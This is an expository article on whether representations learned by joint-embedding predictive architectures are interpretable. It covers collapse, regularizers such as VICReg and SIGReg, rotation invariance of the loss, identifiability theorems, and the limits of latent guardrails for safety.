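# Are representations learned by latent prediction interpretable? Disentanglement, semantic structure and the lack of guarantees

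## Latent prediction and what an interpretable representation would be

A neural network that processes images turns each image into a vector, a list of perhaps a few hundred or a few thousand numbers. This vector is the network's representation, or embedding, of the image, and the space of all such vectors is its latent space. Networks can learn useful representations without human labels through self-supervised learning, in which the training procedure hides part of the data and scores the network on a prediction about the hidden part. Often the network predicts the hidden data itself, as when a language model predicts a missing word or an image model predicts missing pixels. In latent prediction, the network predicts only the representation of the hidden part.

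Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University, proposed a general design for latent prediction in 2022, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). Researchers have since built JEPAs for photographs, video and robot control. How far a person can interpret the vectors these networks learn is an open question, partly because "interpret" has several meanings, and vectors can be interpretable in one sense but not in another.

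### The parts and the loss

The image model I-JEPA, introduced in *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023), is the simplest example of the parts. Given a photograph of a bird on a branch, I-JEPA divides it into small patches and picks four rectangular blocks as targets, each covering 15 to 20 percent of the picture. It also picks one large context block and removes any patches that overlap a target, which leaves about a quarter of the patches. In this example, one of the targets covers the bird's back.

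A context encoder turns the visible patches into vectors, one per patch. A target encoder receives the whole photograph and also produces one vector per patch. The vectors at the position of the bird's back are the prediction targets. Masking applies only to the target encoder's output, so the vector for a patch of feathers can already carry information about the rest of the bird. A smaller network, the predictor, takes the context vectors and a marker for each missing position and predicts each missing vector.

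The loss, the number that training pushes down, is the squared distance between guess and target. Dutta, Vyas and Roy (2026), in *From Alignment to Prediction*, write it in a general form that needs only a small addition for the positions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{JEPA}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| g_\phi\big(f_\theta(x),\, m\big) - \mathrm{sg}\big(f_{\bar\theta}(y)\big) \big\|_2^2$$

Here $x$ is the visible content, $y$ the content to predict and $m$ the missing positions; $f_\theta$ is the context encoder, $g_\phi$ the predictor and $f_{\bar\theta}$ the target encoder. sg means "stop-gradient", discussed below. If the target vector for a patch is (2, 1) and the predictor outputs (1.5, 1), that patch adds 0.25 to the loss.

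The video model V-JEPA 2 works much like I-JEPA, but its hidden regions extend through time as well as space. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder of up to a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video. Their loss sums absolute differences, whereas I-JEPA's sums squared differences. They argue for predicting vectors because the path of a moving object is predictable but the exact position of each blade of grass is not. A model that predicts pixels has to predict the grass anyway, while a model that predicts vectors can learn to leave it out.

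The same team froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video. This version, V-JEPA 2-AC, also takes an action as input and predicts the vectors of the next frame, so it can serve as a world model, a network that predicts what will happen if the robot takes a given action. LeWorldModel (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) is a far smaller world model, with 15 million parameters, trained from scratch on recorded control tasks. It compresses each video frame into one vector and predicts the next frame's vector from the current one and the action.

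### Collapse and its remedies

An encoder that can leave out the grass can also lower its error by leaving out anything else that is hard to predict, and the loss doesn't limit how much it drops. Suppose both encoders output (5, 5, 5) for every image. The predictor then only has to output (5, 5, 5) as well. The error is zero, the lowest value a squared distance can take, but the vectors carry no information about the images. Pixel prediction can't fail this way because the data fix its targets.

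In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) distinguish this complete collapse from dimensional collapse, in which the vectors still vary but only within a small part of the space. Dimensional collapse is harder to notice. An encoder for the rolling ball might keep only the ball's position along one line, and a quick check would miss the problem because the encoder's outputs would still vary.

To guard against collapse, I-JEPA and V-JEPA 2 set the target encoder's weights $\bar\theta$ to a moving average of the context encoder's weights $\theta$. The update after each training step is $\bar\theta \leftarrow \tau\bar\theta + (1-\tau)\theta$, with $\tau$ close to 1. Because of the stop-gradient, the optimizer treats the target vectors as constants, so it can reduce the loss only by moving the predictions towards the targets.

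This works in practice, but nobody has a complete account of why. A constant encoder still achieves zero error, because a slow copy of it is also constant, so the remedy must work by steering training away from that solution. *Drive vs. Decay* (2026) lists several explanations, including that the predictor implicitly pushes training to maintain variance, and adds one of its own. Maes and colleagues also point out that the combination does not in general minimize any well-defined objective. This makes it harder to prove what such an encoder learns, since a proof usually starts from the optimum of a stated objective.

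The other remedies write the requirement into the loss. VICReg, by Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021), in *VICReg*, predates I-JEPA and trains on pairs of distorted views of the same image. With $Z$ and $Z'$ as the batches of vectors for the two views, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VICReg}} = \lambda\, s(Z,Z') + \mu\,[v(Z)+v(Z')] + \nu\,[c(Z)+c(Z')]$$

$$v(Z)=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\max\Big(0,\;\gamma-\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(z^j)+\epsilon}\Big), \qquad c(Z)=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i\neq j}[C(Z)]_{ij}^2$$

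where $s$ is the mean squared distance between paired vectors, $z^j$ is coordinate $j$ across the batch, $d$ is the number of coordinates and $C(Z)$ is the covariance matrix. The variance term $v$ penalizes any coordinate whose standard deviation falls below $\gamma$, which the paper sets to 1. With the paper's settings ($\mu = 25$, $\epsilon = 0.0001$), a completely collapsed encoder has a loss of 49.5 where the bare prediction loss would be zero. An encoder could still escape $v$ by copying one varying number into every coordinate, and the covariance term $c$ closes that exit by penalizing coordinates that vary together.

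VICReg computes these terms on the output of an extra network, the expander, which users discard after training. The vectors people later study are the expander's input, which the loss decorrelates only indirectly.

SIGReg, the regularizer (added loss term) that Balestriero and LeCun propose, asks for more. It pushes the whole cloud of vectors towards an isotropic Gaussian, a round bell-shaped cloud with the same spread in every direction. Testing that directly in hundreds of dimensions is impractical, so SIGReg draws $M$ random directions $a_m$, projects the $N$ vectors of a batch onto each, and checks whether every resulting list of numbers looks like a sample from a standard bell curve:

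$$\mathrm{SIGReg}(Z)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}T(Za_m), \qquad T(h)=N\int\big|\hat\varphi_h(t)-e^{-t^2/2}\big|^2\,w(t)\,dt$$

The function $\hat\varphi_h(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_n e^{ith_n}$ is the characteristic function of the projected numbers, a Fourier transform that uniquely identifies their distribution. The function $e^{-t^2/2}$ is the characteristic function of the standard normal distribution, and the weight $w$ keeps the integral finite. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, a cloud of points whose projections pass the test in every direction has the target distribution. If the test checks only the mean and standard deviation of each projection, the method reduces to VICReg in the limit of many directions.

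LeJEPA, the image method built on SIGReg, needs neither a moving average nor a stop-gradient. It crops each image $n$ into $V$ views and pulls their vectors $z_{n,v}$ towards the mean $\bar z_n$ of the large crops:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LeJEPA}}=(1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{BV}\sum_{n=1}^{B}\sum_{v=1}^{V}\|\bar z_n-z_{n,v}\|_2^2+\frac{\lambda}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V}\mathrm{SIGReg}(Z_v)$$

with $B$ images in a batch and $Z_v$ the batch of vectors for view $v$. LeWorldModel keeps its predictor, and its loss is simply $\|\hat z_{t+1}-z_{t+1}\|_2^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{SIGReg}(Z)$, where $\hat z_{t+1}$ is the predicted vector of the next frame.

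Balestriero and LeCun chose the Gaussian because, under their assumptions, it minimizes the worst-case error of simple predictors later trained on the vectors for an unknown task. Their argument did not consider interpretability. Trained networks also don't quite reach the target. In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) confined batches of 256 vectors with 64 coordinates to a 48-dimensional subspace and optimized them to lower SIGReg. The test accepted every batch as Gaussian, as well as 90 percent of the batches confined to 32 dimensions. Larger batches made the test more sensitive, but more projections did not.

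Vectors from real encoders also deviate from a Gaussian, not just these arguably adversarial batches. The same paper reports that the effective dimension of LeJEPA encoders' vectors stayed well below the nominal one throughout training. A proof that assumes exactly Gaussian vectors therefore relies on an assumption that real encoders measurably violate.

### Neighbouring methods, and the missing picture

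DINO and its relatives, which are often compared with JEPAs, use self-distillation. A student network learns to match the output of a teacher, whose weights are a moving average of the student's, on differently cropped and recoloured versions of the same image. The loss is the cross-entropy between their soft class assignments, not a distance between vectors. Training tends to remove information that differs between the versions, whereas a JEPA predictor is given the position it has to predict, so location can remain in the vectors. The two approaches are still similar. Dutta and colleagues compare the JEPA loss with that of BYOL, an earlier student-teacher method, and the formulas match except for their inputs, which are two distorted views in BYOL and visible and hidden content in a JEPA. Despite its name, LeJEPA is closer to DINO in this respect, since it matches views and has no predictor.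 A finding about LeJEPA may therefore not apply to a model that predicts the next frame from an action.

Masked autoencoders (MAE) hide patches as I-JEPA does, but predict pixels. Their loss is $\|x-D(E(\tilde x))\|_2^2$, where $\tilde x$ is the masked image, $E$ the encoder and $D$ a decoder that turns vectors back into an image. People can look at the decoded image and see mistakes, such as leaves filling the gap in the bird's back.

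A JEPA has no decoder, so its prediction for the bird's back remains a set of vectors, and the only built-in way to check them is to measure their distance from other vectors. Liu (2026), in *Probing the Latent World*, describes this as the loss of a visual verification pathway and regards it as a structural consequence of the design.

Researchers can train a decoder afterwards to show what a latent prediction contains. The I-JEPA paper froze the encoder and predictor, then trained a generative model to turn the averaged prediction into pictures. It compared several samples per prediction, attributing features common to all of them to the vector and features that varied to the decoder. The back of a bird and the top of a car appeared in the correct pose in each sample, while background and fine detail changed. This rule is sensible, but common features can also come from the decoder. A decoder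 that has learned what birds usually look like will draw the usual bird every time, whatever the vector contains. Liu raises the same problem with language models attached to a frozen encoder, where a fluent and accurate description may depend heavily on the language model.

Leaving out the decoder is a design choice, and some other world models include one. According to WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026), PAN 2, which the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released in November 2026, predicts changes in an internal representation and then reconstructs video from it so that people can check the predictions against what happens. A decoder would not settle whether the representation is interpretable, because a correct picture shows that the information is somewhere in the vector but not where or in what form.

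### What "interpretable" can mean

A toy scene illustrates the differences. A ball sits on a track at position $p$, between −1 and 1, and has a colour $c$, from −1 (red) to 1 (blue). The two vary independently and have the same spread. An encoder must represent the scene with a few numbers.

Decodability is how well a probe, a small model trained on the frozen vectors, can predict a known quantity. The obvious encoding $(p, c)$ is perfectly decodable. So is $(p+c,\; p-c)$, since half the sum of the two numbers is the position and half their difference is the colour. Decodability also depends on the probe. A powerful enough probe can find the ball in the raw pixels, even though raw pixels are not an interpretation of the scene, so a good score from a strong probe shows only that the encoder kept the information.

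Disentanglement means that each true factor has its own coordinate or small group of coordinates. The encoding $(p, c)$ is disentangled. In $(p+c,\; p-c)$, both numbers change whenever the ball moves or changes colour, so neither number alone reveals either factor. VICReg's covariance term does not penalise this mixture, because the sum and difference of two independent quantities with equal variance are uncorrelated. The squared error does not penalise it either, because it stays the same under any rotation of the latent space. Whether an encoding is disentangled also depends on which factors are considered the true ones. For someone who regarded $p+c$ and $p-c$ as the real variables of the scene, the mixed encoding would be disentangled.

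Prominence is how strongly a quantity dominates the directions that can be found without labels, such as those of greatest variance. In the encoding $(p,\; 0.01c)$, colour has its own coordinate and a probe can recover it, but its variance is ten thousand times smaller than that of position. Someone exploring this latent space without knowing about colour would probably never find it. A fully red ball and a fully blue ball at the same spot are as close together in this space as two balls of the same colour one percent of the track apart. VICReg would penalize this encoding for its tiny second coordinate, but when there are hundreds of coordinates, many different functions of position can fill nearly all of them and leave colour with one.

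A representation is steerable if moving the vector along some direction changes the intended quantity in the model's output and little else. Suppose the encoding is $(p, c, p)$, with position stored twice, and the predictor uses only the third number. A probe can read position perfectly from the first number, but editing that number doesn't change any prediction. The mixed encoding can also be steerable without being disentangled. Adding the same amount to $p+c$ and to $p-c$ moves the ball without changing its colour, provided the predictor handles the edited vector normally.

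A representation has semantic structure when its clusters, directions or features line up with categories that people have words for. An encoder that sorts all scenes into "red ball" and "blue ball" has semantic structure, even though it loses the ball's position and exact shade. A disentangled encoder can lack it, because people may have no words for the variables that generate a scene, such as the phase of a flickering lamp.

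Published work tends to conflate these properties. For example, the claim that "the latent space encodes physical structure" often rests on a probe score, which is evidence of decodability but not of the other four properties.

### Safety by design

The question matters in practice because LeCun presents world models of this type as a route to safer AI. In his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) calls for systems that are "controllable & safe" and adds "By design, not by fine-tuning", a contrast with language models. AMI Labs, the company he now chairs, promises systems that plan "subject to safety guardrails". Investors have put over $1 billion into the company, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

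The argument behind the slogan is about planning. An encoder represents the current state of the world, and the world model predicts the states that a candidate series of actions would produce. A task objective measures how far the outcome is from the goal, and guardrail objectives add a penalty for unsafe states at any step. The system then searches for the actions with the lowest total. Because the guardrails apply to every decision, the hope is that prompts cannot make the system ignore them, as they can with a fine-tuned chatbot.

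Even if all of that works, it does not make the latent vectors readable, and planning does not require them to be. LeWorldModel's planner receives its goal as an image and picks actions that bring the predicted final vector close to the goal image's vector, so no human has to read the vectors. But an objective computed on latent vectors can only account for information those vectors contain, and a plain distance mostly reflects the features that are prominent in them. With the encoding $(p,\; 0.01c)$, a planner whose goal image shows a red ball at the left end would accept a blue ball there as an almost perfect result. A guardrail such as "keep the arm away from people" needs a function that computes the distance to people from predicted vectors. Decodability may be enough for that, even if each coordinate mixes several factors. But someone has to measure whether that distance can be decoded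 from a given encoder's vectors, on predicted as well as observed frames.

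## Why the training objective does not fix the structure of the representation

A low training loss does not force every encoder to arrange its vectors in the same readable way, so researchers have to measure each encoder separately. Given one trained encoder, we can easily construct others that predict equally well from the same data but spread the true factors over their coordinates differently. The usual regularizers rule out only some of these alternatives.

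### Changing the vectors without changing the loss

Take an encoder $f$, a predictor $g$ and an invertible matrix $A$, and build a new pair:

$$\tilde f(x) = A f(x), \qquad \tilde g(z) = A\, g(A^{-1} z)$$

The new predictor undoes $A$, makes the old prediction and applies $A$ to the result. If the old pair made the error $e = g(f(x)) - f(y)$ on some context $x$ and target $y$, the new pair makes the error $Ae$. When $A$ is a rotation, $Ae$ is as long as $e$, so the squared error on every example stays the same for any $f$ and $g$. Reflections also preserve length, and "rotation" includes them from here on.

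Other matrices stretch some errors and shrink others. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Social-JEPA*, bounded the effect on the loss $\mathcal L$:

$$\sigma_{\min}(A)^2\,\mathcal L \;\le\; \tilde{\mathcal L} \;\le\; \sigma_{\max}(A)^2\,\mathcal L$$

Here $\sigma_{\min}$ and $\sigma_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest factors by which $A$ changes the length of a vector. Shrinking every vector to a tenth of its length cuts the loss to a hundredth without improving the predictions, which is a mild form of collapse. If the loss is zero, both bounds are zero, so any invertible matrix keeps the loss at zero. Any invertible function $h$, even a nonlinear one, also keeps the loss at zero, because the predictor $h(g(h^{-1}(z)))$ turns $h(f(x))$ into $h(f(y))$ without error. Models trained on real data don't reach zero error, so in practice the rotations matter most.

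A neural network can usually make this change through its weights alone. An encoder whose last layer is linear can absorb $A$ into that layer, and a predictor can absorb $A^{-1}$ into its first layer and $A$ into its last. I-JEPA's moving-average target encoder also allows the change, because averaging rotated weights gives the same result as rotating the averaged weights.

### Two factors and a 45-degree turn

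In this version of the ball-on-the-track example, the ball's position $p$ and colour $c$ are independent Gaussian variables, each with mean 0 and variance 1. From one frame to the next, the ball keeps its colour but moves, with a correlation of 0.8 between its old and new positions. We assume that the predictor repeats the current vector, which keeps the arithmetic short.

One encoder outputs $(p, c)$. A second turns that vector by 45 degrees and outputs

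$$u = \frac{p-c}{\sqrt2}, \qquad v = \frac{p+c}{\sqrt2}$$

Say the ball has colour 0.4 and rolls from 1.0 to 1.5. The first encoder's vector goes from (1.0, 0.4) to (1.5, 0.4), a squared error of 0.25. The second encoder's vector goes from about (0.42, 0.99) to (0.78, 1.34). Both numbers have changed, each contributing 0.125, and the total is again 0.25. Averaged over all frames, the two encoders compare as follows:

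| | Encoder $(p, c)$ | Encoder $(u, v)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error per coordinate | 0.4 and 0 | 0.2 and 0.2 |
| Total prediction loss | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Variance of each coordinate | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Covariance | 0 | 0 |
| Share of variance due to position | 100% and 0% | 50% and 50% |

Each coordinate of the second encoder is half position and half colour. A linear probe can still separate the two, but a person who looks at one coordinate can account for only half of the variance in position. Mixing more factors dilutes each one further. After a random rotation of 200 factors, a given factor contributes on average 0.5% of the variance of any one coordinate.

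*DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the harm with a household robot that must slide a cup left without disturbing the knife beside it. If one coordinate mixes the positions of the two objects, changing it moves both. A controller that knew the right combination of coordinates could still move the cup alone, but the training loss does not help find that combination. The loss also does not keep larger groups of factors apart. *SplitJEPA* (2026) points out that a rotation can mix the block of factors that two matched observations share with the block that differs between them.

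This arithmetic assumes that the loss is a squared distance. V-JEPA 2 instead uses a sum of absolute differences, which a rotation can change. In the example, that sum averages about 0.50 for $(p, c)$ and 0.71 for $(u, v)$, so the encoder that keeps position and colour in separate coordinates would have the lower loss. This advantage comes from concentrating the error in few coordinates, and it would vanish if position and colour had independent Gaussian errors of equal size. It is also unclear whether training could exploit the advantage, since the stop-gradient prevents the optimizer from rotating the targets directly.

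### What the regularizers remove

Multiplying the vectors by a matrix $A$ changes their covariance matrix from $C$ to $ACA^\top$. If $C$ is the identity matrix, meaning that all coordinates have variance 1 and no two are correlated, the new covariance matrix is $AA^\top$, which is the identity exactly when $A$ is a rotation. A whitening requirement therefore rules out stretching but allows every rotation.

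VICReg differs slightly, because its variance term sets a minimum but no maximum. Two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 4 and 1 incur no penalty, but rotating them by 45 degrees gives them a covariance of 1.5, which the covariance term penalizes. In such a case, the loss is lowest when the coordinates align with the directions of greatest and least spread. These directions need not match the true factors, and shrinking the larger variance towards the minimum reduces the distance term. Once both variances are at the minimum, rotation no longer changes the loss.

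The expander leaves the encoder's output even less constrained. If that output changes from $y$ to $Ay$, for any invertible matrix $A$, and the expander's first layer absorbs $A^{-1}$, every term of the VICReg loss stays the same at any error level. The loss therefore does not rule out even stretching of the encoder's outputs, which are the vectors people study.

SIGReg pushes the embeddings towards an isotropic Gaussian distribution, which stays the same under rotation. Projecting a rotated vector $Az$ onto a direction $a$ gives the same number as projecting $z$ onto $A^\top a$. Because SIGReg draws its directions uniformly at random, its expected value is the same for every rotation of the embeddings. A single draw may favour some orientation, but Balestriero and LeCun draw new directions at each training step, so these biases don't accumulate.

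Replacing the Gaussian with another rotationally symmetric target does not determine the axes of the representation. SPHERE-JEPA, which *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026) compares with LeJEPA, spreads the vectors evenly over a hypersphere, which has no preferred axes either. Enforcing the target more strictly does not help either. Das and Chaudhari replaced SIGReg with PolarReg, which compares the lengths of the vectors and the angles between them with those of a Gaussian cloud. Its angular term rules out the collapsed batches that SIGReg allowed, but a rotation preserves both lengths and angles. Zheng and colleagues state the general principle that no criterion based only on the distribution of the vectors can detect a rotation of an isotropic Gaussian.

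Under some assumptions, the objective determines the representation up to rotation. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proves this for worlds whose factors are Gaussian. Without such assumptions, the objective can leave more than rotation undetermined. *Good Views Are Not Enough* (Xu, 2026) shows this with a world of four images, made up of two scenes in two versions each. The versions differ in an incidental detail, such as the lighting. The encoder outputs a single number and trains on a prediction loss plus a Gaussian penalty.

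An encoder that ignores the lighting can output only two different values, which fit a bell curve poorly. Assigning 0.1 and 1.3 to the two versions of the first scene, and −0.1 and −1.3 to those of the second, raises the prediction error but fits the curve much better. The total loss is then below 0.369, compared with more than 0.417 for any encoder that ignores the lighting. Xu proved that every optimum separates the two versions of at least one scene, and that swapping their values always produces another optimum. This swap is not a change of sign, which is the only "rotation" possible with a single coordinate.

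A set of four images is very different from a photograph collection, whose continuous variation would make a bell curve easier to fit. Xu also constructed a 512-dimensional case with 513 scenes, two of which supply half the data. Every optimum there also retains some incidental variation, but the proof guarantees only that it accounts for at least 0.015 percent of the variance. The examples refute a general claim of uniqueness, but they don't show how often the problem occurs in trained models.

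Rotating a representation preserves the distances between its vectors, so clusters stay intact and a planner that measures its distance to a goal image chooses the same actions. Rotation also preserves the length of each vector, which can be meaningful. In a LeJEPA encoder trained on the ImageNet-1k photographs, Das and Chaudhari found that pictures of black-footed ferrets far from the centre of their class, which tend to be ambiguous, had shorter vectors. Someone could use vector length to measure ambiguity without knowing what any coordinate represents.

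### Uncorrelated, independent and true

A decorrelated representation is not necessarily disentangled. Its coordinates can be uncorrelated but still dependent, and even independent coordinates may not correspond to the true factors.

Balestriero and LeCun illustrate the first failure with a cloud of points in the shape of an X. One way to make such a cloud is to draw the first coordinate from a bell curve and give the second the same value with a random sign. Each coordinate has variance 1 and their covariance is zero, so VICReg's penalties are zero. But if the first coordinate is 2, the second must be 2 or −2, so the coordinates are not independent. SIGReg does detect this case, because half of the points project to exactly zero along either diagonal.

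If the vectors are jointly Gaussian, uncorrelated coordinates are independent, so the first step holds. The second step still fails, because $u$ and $v$ in the worked example are independent and yet neither is the ball's position or its colour.

The failure also occurs with non-Gaussian variables. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) describes a construction, published by Darmois in 1952, that starts from any variable and builds a second one independent of it. For example, if the ball's position $p$ and colour $c$ are uniform between −1 and 1, the construction can start from the mixture $m = p + c$. The second variable is then the percentile of the ball's position among all balls with the same $m$. When $m$ is 1, positions run from 0 to 1, so a ball at 0.25 is at the 25th percentile. When $m$ is 0, they run from −1 to 1, and the 25th percentile is at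 −0.5.

The percentile is evenly spread between 0 and 100 for every value of $m$, so it is independent of $m$. Together, the two numbers determine the scene completely. A different starting mixture would give a different pair that also passes any test of independence.

### Two impossibility results

Statisticians met this problem long before JEPAs, in independent component analysis (ICA), where the goal is to recover independent sources $s$ from the observations $x = f(s)$ alone. For example, the sources could be people speaking in a room, and the observations could be recordings from several microphones that each pick up a mixture of the voices. If the mixing is linear, the sources can be recovered as long as at most one of them is Gaussian, a standard result that *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) restates.

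An encoder that met SIGReg's target exactly would fail this condition, because all its coordinates would be Gaussian and linear ICA could not separate the factors. VICReg does not prescribe the shape of the distribution, so a non-Gaussian factor may leave non-Gaussian structure in the vectors that ICA could use after training.

For nonlinear mixing, Hyvarinen and Pajunen (1999) proved in *Nonlinear independent component analysis* that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing function is unrestricted, and showed how to construct families of them. These solutions differ in more than the order and scale of the sources.

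The theorem depends on that complete freedom. In the same paper, Hyvarinen and Pajunen showed that for two sources, the solution is unique up to a rotation if the mixing function preserves angles and some further assumptions hold. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) notes that the theorem also concerns samples drawn independently, without temporal or similar structure. Successive video frames depend on each other, so the theorem does not directly cover a JEPA trained on video.

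Later work has used that gap to prove positive results, but the extra information helps only if the loss uses it. In the worked example, the position changes over time and the colour never does, so a search for the direction that stays constant would find the colour. But the squared error adds up the changes over all coordinates, and the sum is 0.4 either way.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a version of the result that is directly about disentanglement. Take two or more independent factors with a joint density $p(z)=\prod_i p(z_i)$. There are infinitely many invertible maps that leave this distribution exactly as it was, although almost everywhere each output depends on each input:

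$$P(f(z)\le u)=P(z\le u) \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j}\neq 0 \ \text{ for all } i, j$$

One such map converts each factor to a bell curve through its percentiles, rotates the result, and converts back. With position and colour again uniform between −1 and 1, a 45-degree rotation sends the scene (0.5, 0) to about (0.37, 0.37). The two new numbers are also uniform and independent.

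Two different accounts of the world therefore fit the same images. One takes position and colour as the basic variables, while the other takes the scrambled pair and adjusts the rendering process so that it produces the same images with the same frequencies. An encoder that is disentangled with respect to the first account is entangled with respect to the second. More images don't help to choose between the accounts, since both predict them equally well.

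The proof rules out a method that works for every conceivable generating process without assumptions about either the model or the data. It applies to a learner trained only on single, unlabelled images, and it assumes independent factors, although Locatello and colleagues expect it to extend to dependent ones. It does not exclude success with labels, with pairs of images whose relation is known, or with video, nor a method that works on the images people actually take and fails on others.

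This theorem does not strictly apply to JEPAs, because they train on related pieces of data, such as two regions of one photograph or two frames of one video. The rotation argument is the more direct obstacle for JEPAs because it starts from the loss they minimize.

### What training selects

These arguments all concern the set of solutions that a loss permits. A training run ends at one solution, and the architecture, optimizer, starting weights and data all influence which one. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) made this point about their own theorem in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. They wrote that the theorem takes no account of the structure of real data, and that some models may naturally converge to the true factors rather than a scrambled version.

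Training could still favor one rotation of the representation over others, but something has to produce that preference. Suppose the starting weights come from a Gaussian distribution, the encoder's last layer and the predictor's first and last layers are linear, and the optimizer is plain gradient descent on a squared error with SIGReg. Rotating the starting weights of those layers then rotates every later step too, on average. Each rotated version of the final encoder is therefore exactly as likely as the original, and a coordinate that matched a true factor would be a coincidence. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, doesn't change this, because a rotation preserves the sum of their squares.

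Actual training is less symmetrical. Zhang and colleagues used AdamW, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, so its path depends on the choice of axes. An encoder whose last step set negative numbers to zero could not produce most rotated versions of its vectors. Activation functions inside a network act on one coordinate at a time, so the inner layers may have meaningful axes even where the output has none. Zhang and colleagues found that separately trained JEPAs often differ by roughly a linear map, and they attribute part of that regularity to architecture and optimization. But even if architecture and optimization favor some axes, those axes need not match the true factors. Disentanglement could therefore arise in a trained JEPA, but there is little reason to expect it in any particular one on these grounds.

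Theory offers little guidance here. Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that identifiability proofs describe the global optimum of a loss with infinite data, and leave out initialization and the course of training. Models with nearly the same loss can differ in kind, so a proof about the optimum may not describe the trained model. Conversely, a large latent space and long training sometimes recover, at least partly, factors that no proof covers. Reizinger and colleagues list the reason for this as an open question.

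The largest early test of what training selects used variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a regularized latent space and reconstruct it. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 of them, using six methods on seven data sets, and scored how well each separated the known factors. The choice of objective explained only 37 percent of the variance in scores. Much of the rest came from the random seed and from settings such as the strength of the regularizer, and a run with poor settings and a good seed could easily outscore one with the best settings and a bad seed. Settings that had worked well on another data set beat a random choice only 59.3 percent of the time. Some of the encoders did separate the factors well, but Locatello and colleagues found no way to identify them without already knowing the factors.

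## Proofs that the true variables can be recovered, and their conditions

The impossibility theorems apply to learners that see only single, unlabelled observations. An identifiability theorem avoids them by adding an assumption about how observations are related, such as how one video frame leads to the next, and an objective that uses this relation. It shows that every optimum of the objective recovers the true factors, up to a stated class of transformations.

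### Earlier proofs

The first useful relation was time. Suppose the ball's position and colour are independent over a whole recording, but in some stretches the ball hardly moves while its colour varies widely, and in others the reverse happens. A scrambled pair of numbers can be independent over the whole recording but dependent within a stretch, so a method that requires independence within every stretch can reject it. Hyvärinen and Morioka proved in 2016 that the true variables can be recovered from changing statistics of this kind, and in 2017 that they can be recovered from temporal dependence. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* extended the approach to any extra observed variable, such as a class label, that shifts the distribution of the factors.

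Slow feature analysis searches for functions of the data that change as slowly as possible over time. In 2014, Sprekeler, Zito and Wiskott proved that it can recover each factor separately, up to a monotonic distortion, if all factors change at different rates. Their algorithm finds the slowest factor, removes every function of it from the data and repeats. Errors build up with each repetition, and Klindt and colleagues put the algorithm's practical limit at about six factors.

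In 2021, Zimmermann and colleagues proved that contrastive learning, which pulls together the vectors of two views of one image and pushes apart those of different images, can recover the true factors under certain conditions. As Reizinger and colleagues explain, the proof assumes that the factors are spread evenly over a hypersphere, that the encoder is invertible, and that the second view's factors scatter around the first's equally in all directions. Real augmentations don't change all factors equally. A heavy crop, for example, can move an object across the frame without changing its species. Rusak and colleagues later relaxed this assumption to let different factors change by different amounts.

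Von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) proved that self-supervised learning can isolate content, the factors that two views share, from style, the factors that can differ between them. Mikulasch and Zenke (2026), in *Predictive Self-Supervised Learning Provably Identifies Stochastic Signals Under Nuisance*, point out that this proof requires the content to be exactly the same in both views. In a video of the rolling ball, only the colour would count as content. The position would count as style because it changes from frame to frame, even though a world model needs it.

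### A theorem for LeJEPA

Klindt and colleagues proved the first identifiability theorem for a JEPA. In the world they assume, there are $N$ factors $z$, and an unknown process $g$ renders them as an observation $x = g(z)$. The factors are independent, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The factors of the second view come from those of the first:

$$z' = \rho z + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta$$

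Here $\eta$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the views, which is the same for every factor. The encoder $f$ has exactly $N$ outputs, and $h(z) = f(g(z))$ is the map from the true factors to those outputs. LeJEPA's training then becomes

$$\min_h\; \mathbb{E}\,\|h(z')-h(z)\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad h(z)\sim\mathcal N(0,I_N)$$

The constraint represents a perfectly minimized SIGReg term. Because each output has variance 1, the loss equals $2N - 2\sum_i \mathbb{E}[h_i(z')h_i(z)]$. Minimizing the loss therefore means maximizing the correlation of each output with itself across the two views.

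To find which functions of the factors have the highest correlation, Klindt and colleagues use the Hermite polynomials, which begin with $z$, $z^2-1$ and $z^3-3z$. Moving from one view to the next shrinks the expected value of each polynomial by a fixed factor:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{He}_k(z')\mid z] = \rho^k\,\mathrm{He}_k(z)$$

For example, if $\rho = 0.9$ and a factor $z$ equals 2, its expected value in the next view is $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$. The quadratic polynomial $z^2-1$ equals 3, and its expected value in the next view is $0.81 \times 3 = 2.43$.

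Every output is a sum of such polynomials and their products, and parts of different degree do not correlate across views. If $w_d$ is the share of an output's variance at degree $d$, its correlation across views is

$$w_1\rho + w_2\rho^2 + w_3\rho^3 + \dots \;\le\; \rho$$

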